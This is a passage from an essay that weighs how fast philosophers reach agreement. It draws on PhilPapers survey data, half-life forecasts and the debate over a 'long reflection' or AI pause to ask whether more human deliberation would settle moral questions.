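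His other argument, which does not rely on history, is that a society could be badly wrong about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign poverty, war or what it owes to future people, often in either of two opposite directions. Suppose that on each of fifteen independent issues we are 95 percent sure we are not catastrophically wrong. The chance that we are not catastrophically wrong on any of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent, so we are more likely than not to be catastrophically wrong on at least one.

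The result depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the fifteen possible errors excluded one another, the chance that we are making one of them would be 75 percent. If a single mistaken principle lay behind them all, it would be only 5 percent. Evan Williams thinks his figures are conservative, since a full list would be longer and many of the errors are opposites. He also chose the 5 percent chance for each error as an illustration. But the total is comfortably low only if we are very confident about many separate policies, and the history of slavery gives us little reason to be.

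Evan Williams concludes that society should treat intellectual progress as urgent, at a cost comparable to that of fighting a war, and should stay rich and flexible enough to change course quickly once it recognises an error. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues from the same premise that AI systems should decide instead, because they would make fewer moral errors. Williams worries about poverty, rigid constitutions and voters who ignore experts, but he probably underrates how long people can fail to act on a moral view they already hold. The British public had the money, the legal power and the right opinion for decades before it acted against slavery. Brown compares this with eating meat, which he thinks people know to be cruel but continue out of habit. If he is right, we already know about some of our moral catastrophes.

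This history gives some support for trusting human inquiry to find the right answer eventually, but less than it seems to, because any list of moral errors leaves out the ones nobody has discovered.

The history of slavery does not support trusting that people will find the right answer in time. Slave traders put some 12 million Africans on ships for the Americas after the Valladolid debate ended, about 2.1 million of them between 1811 and 1850, after Britain had banned its own trade. Human inquiry did not avert disaster for those who died in slavery, and they gained nothing from slavery's later condemnation.

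Slaveholding societies did not lock slavery in permanently, though the United States came close. In 1861 Congress, trying to prevent a civil war, passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred later amendments from restoring that power. Evan Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might turn out to be wrong. Only a few states ratified it before the war ended its chances of adoption, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

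## Measuring agreement among philosophers today

People have more or less stopped arguing about slavery, the syllogism and the gamblers' pot. To find out how far philosophers agree on questions that are still open, Chalmers and David Bourget, another philosopher of mind, surveyed them in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Comparing the two surveys is the most direct way to look for convergence among living philosophers, though eleven years is a short time in which to find any.

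### Whom the surveys reached

For *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, 62 of them in the United States and 18 in Britain, to take a survey. They chose 89 of the departments by their score in a reputational ranking and the other ten for comparable strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of the people invited, 931 (47 percent) completed the survey.

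Each of the thirty questions was a short label with two to four rival answers, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it. They could also accept or reject both, call the question unclear, deny that it has an answer, remain undecided, say they didn't know the issue well enough, or skip it. The published results combine "accept" and "lean towards" and put nearly everything else under "other", so the 57 percent reported for physicalism includes people who only lean towards it.

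In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers defend the short labels, arguing that longer wording would bring in arbitrary choices and new ambiguities. They concede that some labels, such as "naturalism", have no single standard meaning, so two people who choose the same label may hold different views.

The second survey was broader. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, nearly all of whom work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. Everyone answered 40 of the 100 questions and a random ten of the other 60, and could choose to answer the rest.

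People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. In 2009 the two researchers guessed the gender of non-respondents from their first names, found that women and Canadians had replied less often than others, and reweighted the answers. No main result moved by as much as a percentage point. In 2020 they corrected for gender and field of work. The share of respondents who specialized in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge was about one and a half times their share of the profession. The correction lowered support for atheism from 66.4 to 64.9 percent. Belief in a knowable world outside the mind had one of the larger changes, falling from 78.6 to 75.2 percent.

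These corrections can adjust only for traits that the researchers could look up. If the 77 percent who did not respond in 2020 were ten points less likely to be atheists than respondents of the same gender and field, the true share of atheists would be nearly eight points lower than reported, and reweighting would not reveal the difference.

The answers also depend somewhat on the order of the questions. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who chose an answer, 89 percent would switch the trolley if they saw that question first, but only about 78 percent would if they saw the footbridge case first. (One table in the 2023 paper reverses these figures, but the text and a more detailed table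 both show the direction given here.) The gap of about twelve points is as large as the biggest change in any answer between 2009 and 2020. Such a large order effect seems to be unusual. Bourget and Chalmers checked 9,900 ordered pairs of questions and found only one other effect of comparable strength, between two questions with no obvious connection.

### What philosophers believed in 2009

Eighty-two percent said there is a world outside the mind that people can know about. Seventy-three percent chose atheism and 15 percent theism. Fifty-seven percent chose physicalism and 27 percent rejected it, while 56 percent chose moral realism and 28 percent rejected it.

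Philosophers were most divided on what makes an act right. Deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, drew 26 percent. Consequentialism, the view that only results matter, drew 24 percent. Virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, drew 18 percent. The remaining 32 percent gave some other response.

Bourget and Chalmers concluded that there is "famously no consensus" on most major philosophical questions. That is fair, but philosophers agreed more than they thought. In a companion survey, 216 members of the target group guessed how their colleagues had answered, and the average guess was off by about 15 percentage points. They expected 53 percent of those who took a side on moral realism to be realists, but 67 percent were. They expected an even split on whether some statements are true purely because of their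 meaning, but the split was 71 to 29. Philosophers' impressions of how divided they are therefore aren't very reliable, though they make up much of the informal evidence in the debate about progress.

### Eleven years of drift

Drift is the change between two surveys in the share of philosophers who hold a view. Subtracting the 2009 headline figure from the 2020 one gives the wrong answer, because the surveys used different methods. Atheism, for example, seems to drop by six points. But the 2020 survey included many more kinds of department, its form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and its headline percentages leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue.

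Bourget and Chalmers therefore prefer a comparison that uses 648 respondents from 100 departments chosen by nearly the same criteria as in 2009 and counts the answers the same way. On that comparison, atheism gained 1.4 points. The table gives both sets of figures, and its last column shows the change among people who answered both surveys. For the three theories of right action, the table counts only respondents who chose a single theory.

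| Answer | 2009 (%) | 2020, all respondents (%) | 2020, comparable departments (%) | Drift (points) | Change among the same people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowable external world | 81.6 | 79.5 | 83.2 | +1.6 | −2.1 |
| Atheism | 72.8 | 66.9 | 74.2 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Physicalism | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.4 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 62.1 | 59.9 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Deontology | 25.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
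| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.4 | 21.3 | −2.3 | −5.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 | +2.7 |

Deontology is the most popular theory of right action in the comparable departments, while virtue ethics is the most popular in the wider profession. Each leads with a quarter of respondents or fewer.

The largest changes were on technical questions. Support for classical logic fell from 51.6 to 39.8 percent. Support for invariantism, the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every conversation, fell from 31.1 to 21.0 percent. Support for the view that laws of nature are more than regularities in what happens fell by 8.8 points. Apart from the general rise in "other" answers, views on how proper names refer to people and whether science describes the world as it is barely changed.

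Bourget and Chalmers allow for that rise with a measure they call swing. They subtract the average share of all the listed answers to a question from the share of one answer, and measure how the difference changes between surveys. In 2009 non-classical logic had 15.4 percent and classical logic 51.6, an average of 33.5, so non-classical logic was 18.1 points below the average. In 2020 it had 17.0 percent against 39.8, which put it 11.4 points below. The swing towards it was 6.7 points, the second largest in the survey.

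Yet its share rose by only 1.6 points, while the share of "other" answers rose by ten. Some of the latter increase may reflect real doubt about whether there is one correct logic, and some may come from the new form. A large swing can therefore occur without much convergence on any view.

The full table of results has figures for both years on 29 of the original questions, which allows a more general test. Across these questions, the most popular answer's share averaged 49.0 percent in 2009 and 47.8 percent in 2020. Excluding "other" answers, the average went from 65.0 to 65.6 percent. By either measure, philosophers in these departments agreed about as much in 2020 as in 2009.

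### Changed minds and new colleagues

A profession's opinions can shift because its members change their minds or because new members replace old ones. Comparing the answers of people who took both surveys roughly separates these two causes. Most swings among these people were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

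I would be a weak inference if it rested on those figures alone, because they are net figures.

If 10 percent of a group gave up physicalism and 9 percent adopted it, support for physicalism in the group would drop by one percentage point, even though almost a fifth of its members had changed their minds. The published tables do not separate the two kinds of change.

Some of the net changes were sizeable. Between the two surveys, the share of these philosophers who would switch the trolley fell from 74.8 to 67.4 percent, and support for consequentialism fell by 5.7 percentage points. Both are shifts away from the idea that the right act is the one with the best total result.

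Atheism, physicalism and belief in a knowable external world each became slightly more common in the departments but slightly less common among the philosophers who answered both surveys. The gains therefore seem to come from new appointments and departures, and from differences in who chose to reply. Those who answered both surveys were already atypical in 2009, when 78.6 percent of them were atheists, compared with 72.8 percent of all respondents.

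Bourget and Chalmers also compared how views shifted among repeat respondents and among everyone else in the departments. The departments moved towards the view that people can know some things independently of experience, while repeat respondents moved against it. Views that gained more among the newcomers were often more popular with younger philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers conclude that age explains much of the difference, but not all.

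If philosophers' views change because younger philosophers replace older ones, the views that differ most by age should be the most likely to shift. In 2020 the widest age gap was over eating animal products. Younger philosophers were more likely to think it wrong to eat any of them (a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth), and older ones were more likely to see nothing wrong with eating meat. Overall, 48 percent accepted eating both meat and other animal products, 27 percent rejected only meat and 18 percent rejected both. Atheism, physicalism and moral realism are not among the views most strongly related to age, so retirements alone are unlikely to shift them much.

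Even the gap about food is hard to extrapolate. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in opinion. The 2009 survey didn't include the question, and a single survey can't show whether today's young vegans will still be vegans at sixty.

### What specialists think

In 2020, 78 percent of philosophers of religion who took a side on whether there is a god were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers who took a side. An outsider who trusts the experts on this question will therefore get opposite answers from the specialists and from the profession as a whole.

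This may be because the arguments for God look better to those who know them well, or because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data can't show the direction of influence.

About 22 percent of all respondents who took a side were theists. For selection alone to produce a field that is 78 percent theist, theists would have to be roughly twelve times as likely as atheists to specialise in it. That ratio is large but believable, since someone who thinks there is no god has little reason to make a career of studying divine attributes. Selection probably explains much of the gap, though a survey of what people believed before they specialised would be much better evidence.

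Selection is a less natural explanation in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. An open box holds a thousand dollars, and you may take the closed box or both. Among philosophers who chose an answer, 77 percent of decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 54 percent of the others. Few people probably entered the field because they already favoured taking both. Studying the arguments may well have persuaded them, although teachers can also pass on their school's favoured answer even if it is wrong.

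Most differences between specialists and other philosophers are smaller. In 2009 the average gap was about 9 points. In 2020, 67 percent of philosophers of mind who took a side were physicalists, compared with 61 percent of others, and 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics endorsed deontology, compared with 37 percent of others. In 2009 specialists were also somewhat more likely to reject the choice of answers altogether (15.4 percent compared with 12.2 percent). Knowing more about a subject seems to shift opinion without bringing it close to unanimity.

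### How many philosophers can be right

The surveys limit how many philosophers can be right, though they can't show which answers are true. If the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one is correct, so the share of philosophers who are right can't exceed the share who chose the most popular answer. In 2009 that upper limit was 73 percent on God, 57 percent on the mind, 56 percent on moral realism and 26 percent on what makes an act right. The share who are right reaches the limit only if the most popular answer is true. On what makes an act right, the most popular answer was deontology, but if virtue ethics is true, only 18 percent were right.

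The same figures also set a floor on error. If exactly one of the three theories of right action is correct, at least 42 percent of respondents chose a wrong one. That minimum is the combined share of the other two theories if deontology is correct. The 32 percent who gave some other response are harder to classify. Many were probably undecided, which is not a mistake, and some probably held a mixed view. In 2020 about 15 percent of respondents endorsed more than one of the theories. If a mixture is correct, neither the ceiling nor the floor applies as it stands.

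Anyone who has to decide how to treat new kinds of minds will need answers to several philosophical questions at once. In 2009, at most 26 percent of philosophers could have been right about all of God, the mind, moral realism and right action, because no more than that could have been right about the most divided of these questions. If their views on the four questions were unrelated, the maximum would be 6 percent. The views are related, since atheists tend to be physicalists, so the true maximum is higher than that.

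Broad labels also make agreement look greater than it is. In the full 2020 survey, 62 percent of respondents favored moral realism, but a more detailed question divided respondents into realists who think moral facts are part of the natural world (32 percent), realists who think they are not (27 percent), and several other camps. Similarly, 52 percent favored physicalism, but only 33 percent favored the most popular theory of consciousness, which defines a mental state by what it does.

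### Years to agreement

Dividing the remaining gap by the rate of drift gives a crude estimate of how long agreement would take. If a view has 60 percent support and gained 4 points in eleven years, it would take another 55 years at that rate to reach 80 percent. The table applies this to three real questions, using the comparable departments. The last column shows the same calculation without the "other" answers in either year.

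| Answer | Share in 2020 (%) | Gap to 80% (points) | Drift in 11 years (points) | Years to 80% | Years to 80%, without "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 74.2 | 5.8 | +1.4 | 46 | already past it |
| Moral realism | 59.9 | 20.1 | +3.5 | 63 | 39 |
| Physicalism | 57.4 | 22.6 | +0.9 | 276 | 86 |

For deontology and consequentialism the method gives no date at all, since both lost support.

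These estimates are too unstable to plan around. The estimate for physicalism drops from 276 years to 86 when we change how we count people who declined to pick a side. Among those who answered both surveys, support for physicalism fell, so if that trend continued, it would never become the consensus.

Sampling error is at least as serious. If the respondents in the two years were independent random samples, chance could easily shift the measured drift in physicalism by five points in either direction, so the true drift could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. Agreement would reach 80 percent in about 42 years at the upper figure and never at the lower one. The real margin is probably somewhat narrower, because some people answered both surveys and the surveys covered a large part of a small population, but non-response adds other errors. The measured drifts for atheism and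 moral realism are also within the margin, so none of the three is clearly different from zero.

A straight-line projection also assumes that the last doubters are as easy to win over as the first. If we leave out the "other" answers and assume instead that the odds of a philosopher being a physicalist rise by the same factor every eleven years, physicalism would reach 80 percent in about 100 years. Reaching 95 percent, which is closer to what a settled question requires, would take about 360 years, compared with about 200 on a straight line. Opinion can also reverse. Between 2009 and 2020, the leading answer changed on two of the 29 questions, one about whether aesthetic value is objective and one about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them.

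There doesn't seem to have been a third survey to show whether any of these changes continued. PhilPapers describes the 2020 survey as its most recent, and Bourget and Chalmers announce no successor on the official results website, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Two surveys can show only one change over time, which is too little to distinguish a trend from a short-term fluctuation.

### Agreement the surveys miss

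Optimists about philosophy reply that surveys like these leave out questions on which philosophers do agree. Bryan Frances argues that philosophers agree on many smaller claims, including which considerations count for or against a theory and what would follow if it were true. Cappelen also doubts that the available evidence shows a failure to converge. Stoljar thinks a label such as "Mind" covers only the latest in a series of problems and leaves out the earlier ones that philosophers have resolved.

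The way Bourget and Chalmers chose their questions supports this complaint. They wanted widely known questions with a standard set of rival answers, which rules out claims that nobody disputes. They made a partial exception for the external world, partly to find out how many people still held the "old, dead" positions of idealism and scepticism. That question produced the widest agreement in the 2009 survey, though about 9 percent chose one of those two positions.

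The 2020 survey contains more of the agreement that Frances has in mind. Asked which groups have at least some conscious members, 95 percent of respondents included adult humans and 89 percent included cats, while 89 percent ruled out particles. Philosophers disagree about what consciousness is, but they classify many cases the same way. Respondents also largely agreed on some practical questions. About 82 percent thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 percent thought capital punishment was wrong, though academics' shared politics may explain part of this agreement.

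But one result counts against the optimists. In 2020, 24 percent of respondents still accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which Gettier is supposed to have refuted in the textbook example of a small philosophical result that everyone accepts. Among specialists in the theory of knowledge who picked one of the listed answers, the share was 20 percent. Some of them may build the absence of luck into the word "justified", in which case Gettier's example does not count against their view. Still, the share is well above the one in ten that the lenient rule allows, so Russell's question about what separates knowledge from error should lose its credit, and the lenient score given earlier to his list drops from 6 to 5 out of 13.

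It is also unclear whether agreement on small questions leads to agreement on big ones. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a London School of Economics notice about a paper by the philosopher Lewis Ross, reports his observation that philosophers now break big questions into ever smaller ones but are notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other's work. A physicist can build on a colleague's measurement without repeating it. If philosophers insist on judging every step for themselves, they may never combine the details they agree on into an agreed answer.

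When philosophers were asked whether there is any philosophical progress, 42 percent said a lot, 47 percent said a little and 4 percent said none. Correcting for who replied to the survey lowers the "a lot" figure by about three points.

Agreement on a specific claim can also go out of date. In 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, 82 percent of respondents denied that any AI system at the time was conscious, and 3 percent thought that some were. When asked whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39 percent said yes or leaned that way, 27 percent said no, and about a third took neither side.

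## Estimating what more time would bring

Two surveys eleven years apart can't show what another century of philosophy would bring. An estimate has to start with why philosophy is slow, because more time or more people would weaken only some of the causes.

### Why agreement comes so slowly

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers argues that philosophy makes less progress than mathematics and science because its arguments for strong conclusions almost always include a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. Mathematicians and scientists start from axioms and observations that nearly everyone accepts, and still reach strong and surprising conclusions. A believer can answer the argument from evil by giving up the claim that God is all-powerful. A physicalist can grant that we can imagine a body like ours without experience, and attribute this to the way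 we think about experience. Each surviving version of a theory then faces new arguments and splits again. Chalmers compares the result to the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure that remains just as intricate when magnified.

If Chalmers is right, fifty more years would bring subtler versions of today's theories, held by roughly the same shares of philosophers. A thousand years would bring the same unless someone found a method with premises that nobody could comfortably deny, and ten times as many philosophers would mostly make the theories split faster. The last century supports this. Philosophers tried formal logic, the analysis of ordinary language, the close description of experience, feminist criticism and experiments on people's intuitions, and Chalmers thinks each brought insight but not agreement on a big question. He has noticed that people are easier to persuade when they have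 no settled view. He suspects that his argument with Andy Clark that a mind can extend beyond the skull won more converts than his arguments against physicalism. Philosophers might therefore agree sooner on new questions, such as how to count copies of a digital mind, if they reach them before people take sides.

Many philosophers prefer to explain philosophy's slow progress by the new disciplines that split off from it and take the settled questions with them. If they are right, answers will keep accumulating outside philosophy departments. One new field might appear in fifty years and several in a thousand, and having more philosophers would make it more likely that someone invents the method that founds one. Chalmers names the formal study of meaning and the young science of consciousness as recent examples. But he points out that this account explains why the remaining questions are unsettled,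 not why these particular questions remain. Unless it was luck, something about them makes them hard, and that would still be true in a thousand years.

There may also be no facts to find. If nothing makes one answer about right action better than another, more time and more people will not help, and any agreement would be a change of fashion. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics, but finds it implausible for philosophy as a whole. Even if the view is right, whether there are moral facts would still be a question with an answer, and philosophers disagree about it.

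Verbal disputes would be the easiest cause of disagreement to remove. Two people who mean different things by "free will" may both be right, and a few years of careful work could show this without a larger profession. Chalmers thinks such disputes are common, but that a real disagreement often remains after both sides explain their terms, and that the mind–body problem is not verbal. If confusion over words were the main obstacle, the century English-speaking philosophers have spent clarifying terms should have produced more agreement.

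The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the obstacle is the human mind, which evolved for other tasks. The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen reaches the same conclusion by an argument from probability. He supposes that some level of intelligence would be enough to answer the big questions. People can't be far above that level, or they would have answered them already, and it would be a coincidence if they were just at it, so they are probably below it. In that case no number of years or philosophers would be enough unless people became more intelligent, which is one of the things Dai hopes a pause would allow. Chalmers replies that the coincidence has already happened in science and mathematics, where people seem to be only just clever enough to answer an enormous range of questions. This is a good reply, and it is stronger if questions differ in difficulty, because some are then bound to be just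 within reach.

Philosophers' working habits may matter too. Lewis Ross, a philosopher at LSE, has noticed how little his colleagues rely on one another's findings, and he wonders whether academic careers reward disagreement. If this is the problem, ten times as many philosophers would write ten times as many papers and agree no more than before. The profession's growth over the past half-century looks like a small test of this prediction.

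Ross does find that trust works among people who share assumptions. Voting theorists who accept the same axioms, for example, build on each other's proofs. He argues that one such group could know the answer to a big question while the rest of the field rejects it. But rival groups can't all be right, so most are probably wrong, and a government would have no way of telling which to believe. A thousand more years of this kind of inquiry might produce the truth without anyone outside one school being able to use it.

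Habits can change, however, and reform might achieve in fifty years what waiting would not. Philosophy News' *Organizing for Answers* asks what institutions philosophers would want if they aimed to answer big questions, and leaves readers to propose some. Chalmers doubts that reform would be enough. Scientists also have careers to protect, and he finds it hard to believe that funding and incentives alone explain why people have sequenced the human genome but not solved the mind–body problem.

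### Is ethics still young?

The most hopeful explanation is that ethics has barely started. In *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He thought belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely. He also argued that high hopes were not irrational, since nobody could predict whether ethics would end in agreement, as mathematics does. Reviewing Parfit's later book *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard comments that a mature ethics might take generations, as any science might.

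If Parfit was right that secular ethics is young, another fifty years would matter a great deal, since beginners learn quickly. In that case, a larger profession would also speed up progress, and a thousand years might well be enough. But it is doubtful that secular ethics began so recently. Leiter (2009) pointed out in *Is "Secular Moral Theory" Really Relatively Young?* that ethics courses often begin with Aristotle, while physics courses never do. He added that even if we exclude the ancients, secular ethics has had some 250 years, compared with about 150 for secular biology, which has achieved far more.

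The philosophers who replied to Leiter disagreed with him and with one another. Bill Edmundson argued that moral theory could become generally secular only after biologists had explained human origins without a creator, and that this gave natural science a head start of at least a century. Another reader thought Parfit's hopes rested less on the absence of God than on a new method, in which philosophers test principles against judgements about particular cases, allow theories to be complicated, and leave questions about the nature of morality for later. On the other side, a reader noted that some very young sciences, such as genome sequencing, are progressing easily. Stephen Nayak-Young asked what explains the slow progress of the theory of knowledge and metaphysics, which nobody blames on religion.

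Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, disputes the premise about religion, arguing that religious belief need not have blocked moral reasoning. Most Western Christian thinkers held that human reason can discover what God commands, which is why Catholic moralists could borrow so much from Aristotle. He also observes that secular people disagree among themselves about life, death and equality, and that the ancient world accepted slavery as firmly as we reject it.

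Parfit spent much of *On What Matters* trying to show that three rival moral theories, properly developed, lead to the same principles. Nine years after the book, the 2020 survey found that no theory of right action had the support of more than a quarter of the profession. Sixty years after the date Parfit gave for its start, ethics still lacks the quick early gains that a young science usually has. This weakens the case for high hopes over the next fifty years, but it is little guide to the next thousand.

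### A forecast with a 300-year half-life

Several of these causes probably operate together, and nobody knows in what proportion. A simple model can still show what a given pace would imply. Suppose a question has the same small chance of being settled every year, however long people have worked on it. Its half-life is the time by which the chance that it has been settled reaches one half. With a half-life of 300 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly chance is about 1 in 430, and the chance within *t* years is 1 − (½)^(*t*/300). Epoch AI, a research group, explains the same kind of model in a guide to one well-known forecast of when advanced AI would arrive.

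| Half-life | 30 years | 50 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | All of five questions in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 19% | 29% | 88% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 300 years | 7% | 11% | 50% | 90% | 59% |
| 1,000 years | 2% | 3% | 19% | 50% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the five questions are independent, so their chances multiply. At a 300-year half-life that gives 0.90 to the power of 5, or 59 percent. Over fifty years the chance of settling all five is about 1 in 65,000, while the chance of settling at least one is 44 percent. A fifty-year pause could therefore be well worth having if any one of the five answers would be enough, but it would almost certainly be too short to settle them all.

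Needing several answers also changes when extra time is most valuable. Each extra decade adds a little less than the one before to the chance of answering a single question, while the chance of answering all five hardly rises at first and climbs fastest about 700 years in. Dai has made a similar point about AI risk, that a longer wait can bring increasing returns if several problems all have to be solved.

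### Counting the questions that are still open

A half-life estimated from successes alone will be too short. The five cases from logic, mathematics and the theory of knowledge took a total of 345 years to settle, counting from when someone posed each question precisely. That is an average of 69 years, or a half-life of about 48. Russell's thirteen questions have each been open since at least 1912, which adds 1,482 years and no settlements under the strict rule. Pooling the two lists gives five settlements in 1,827 years and a half-life of about 250 years, five times as long. Even the pooled figure is too short, because the five cases were picked for having succeeded.

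Researchers have made the same correction for mathematics. In 2010, two writers in *New Scientist* used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to give even odds that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. That problem asks, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions they can quickly check. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) instead used 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. It could not reject the hypothesis that a conjecture has a constant 1 percent chance of being solved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, with half of conjectures solved within about 69.

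They also found a subtler bias. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, tripling every 55 years, so most conjectures are recent, and any recent conjecture that has already been proved must have been proved quickly. If the true average wait for a proof is 100 years, the average among conjectures proved so far will be only about 33 years.

Their own forecast shows how easily such estimates go wrong. They gave P versus NP a 41 percent chance of being solved by 2024. A 1 percent chance per year gives that figure if we count from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But they were writing in 2012, when it had already gone unsolved for four decades, and counting from then, the same yearly chance gives only 11 percent. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

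In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts. The group used a standard method from medical statistics, in which an open conjecture counts for as long as it has been open and then drops out, like a patient still alive when a trial ends. The estimated half-life was about 100 years, with a best fit of 117. Bergal warns that people may remember some old conjectures mainly because someone solved them, and others because they were so hard. These two biases would push the estimate in opposite directions.

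All of these figures describe mathematics done by people. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI systems have begun to settle conjectures left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, so we can no longer use these figures to predict how long a conjecture will stay open.

A constant yearly chance also implies that a question's age has no bearing on how likely it is to be settled next year, which is hard to believe. Suppose that half of all questions have a half-life of 100 years and people can never settle the other half. After 300 years, seven-eighths of the first group have been settled, so a question that is still open has only an 11 percent chance of belonging to it. Each century of failure is therefore some evidence for McGinn's pessimism.

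The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that whatever has lasted for some time has even odds of lasting at least as long again. By this rule, a question open for 2,400 years would have about a 2 percent chance of being settled in the next fifty. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* finds little reason to adopt the rule and objects that it assumes human institutions are very durable. The rule gave the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, a one in ten chance of publishing for at least another 1,107 years. The rule looks less absurd for philosophical questions, which can outlast any journal, but it ignores everything we know about a question except its age.

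### Calendar years or working years

Settling a question takes people's work, so it may make more sense to count years of work rather than calendar years. By that measure, fifty years with ten times as many philosophers equal 500 ordinary years, and the chance of settling a question with a 300-year half-life rises from 11 to 69 percent. If work has diminishing returns, so that ten times the people produce only about three times the progress, the chance is 31 percent. If Ross is right about how philosophers work, the chance may be barely above 11 percent.

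The working-years clock also changes how we measure the past. Suppose the number of philosophers has grown by 2 percent a year for several centuries, about as fast as the list of conjectures. Then all past philosophical work amounts to only about fifty years at today's numbers, and another fifty years at those numbers would double it. Gott's rule would then give the 2,400-year-old question a 50 percent chance of being settled in that time, compared with 2 percent if we count calendar years. No other choice in the forecast matters as much as the choice of clock. Optimists about human inquiry usually have working years in mind when they say that philosophy has hardly been tried.

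## How a long period of human reflection could go wrong

Calendar years and working years measure progress only if people keep arguing freely for as long as they need to. During a period set aside for reflection, people might not be free to argue, or the period might end before they finish.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea of a long reflection, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 and Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, a state Ord calls existential security. People would then work out what kind of future is best while keeping as many options open as possible. They would wait until afterwards to take irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies.

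Ord guesses that a long reflection would take centuries or more. MacAskill has spoken of 10,000 years and even of a million. He thinks such delays are trivial compared with what is at stake. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is proportionally the same as seven hours in an 80-year life. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people working on the questions, though MichaelA supposes that many of them would only help indirectly, by keeping the economy going.

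Ord would let ordinary life continue during the period of reflection. He models it on the Renaissance, when people pursued intellectual projects in many fields over several centuries. He would minimise lock-in, and suggests that a very large majority might have to agree to the gravest choices, such as deliberate extinction. In a 2026 comment he added that he would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or a spread through the galaxy, until people could show that the risk was low or unavoidable. Meanwhile, they could build narrower and safer tools.

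AI plays a larger part in MacAskill's 2018 version. AI systems would produce moral arguments and people would judge them, perhaps very gradually handing more of the decisions to AI. Ord says he envisaged a long reflection before superintelligence, so his version is the better test of human-driven inquiry.

An AI pause would be shorter than a long reflection and would stop only one technology. Governments would go on competing, companies would go on trading, and nobody would have to remove every other danger first. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that both ideas are incomplete, because supporters of a pause don't say when it should end and the word "reflection" suggests that people have only lacked time to think. Dai believes that people are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI, and proposes a long effort to correct those flaws, with no guarantee of success. Ord replied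 that he sees this as part of the same project.

### Hanson's world government

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would require a tyranny (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021). Societies normally change when many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. Nobody decided, for example, that whole cities should depend on cars. Preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would therefore mean supervising nearly everything, whereas preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic means stopping a few exceptional events. Hanson thinks only a world government could supervise that much.

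He also expects that people living under such a regime would get used to a static world of debate, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

Ord calls this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. This is the strongest reply to Hanson, because banning two or three technologies takes far less power than banning all change. Governments already restrict nuclear weapons without a world government, though imperfectly, and the largest AI data centres are also hard to hide. But if ordinary change continues, people's values will keep shifting for reasons unrelated to argument, and whoever reaches a verdict after a thousand years may have inherited values shaped by that drift.

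Someone still has to decide which changes count as radical. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant proposed a hard line only against changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on cost and coordination, and that if people accept large enough costs, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible. He is right that the line is not a natural one, so whoever draws it would hold great power.

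Hanson also expects less from reflection than Ord does. He would prefer an unconstrained version of the "age of em" he has described, a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, to an eternal long reflection. He isn't confident that a century of reflection would lead people to choose constraints that improved that economy. If he is right, hardly any delay would be worthwhile, so his disagreement with Ord depends on how much human reflection has achieved so far.

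### Whether people would keep making progress

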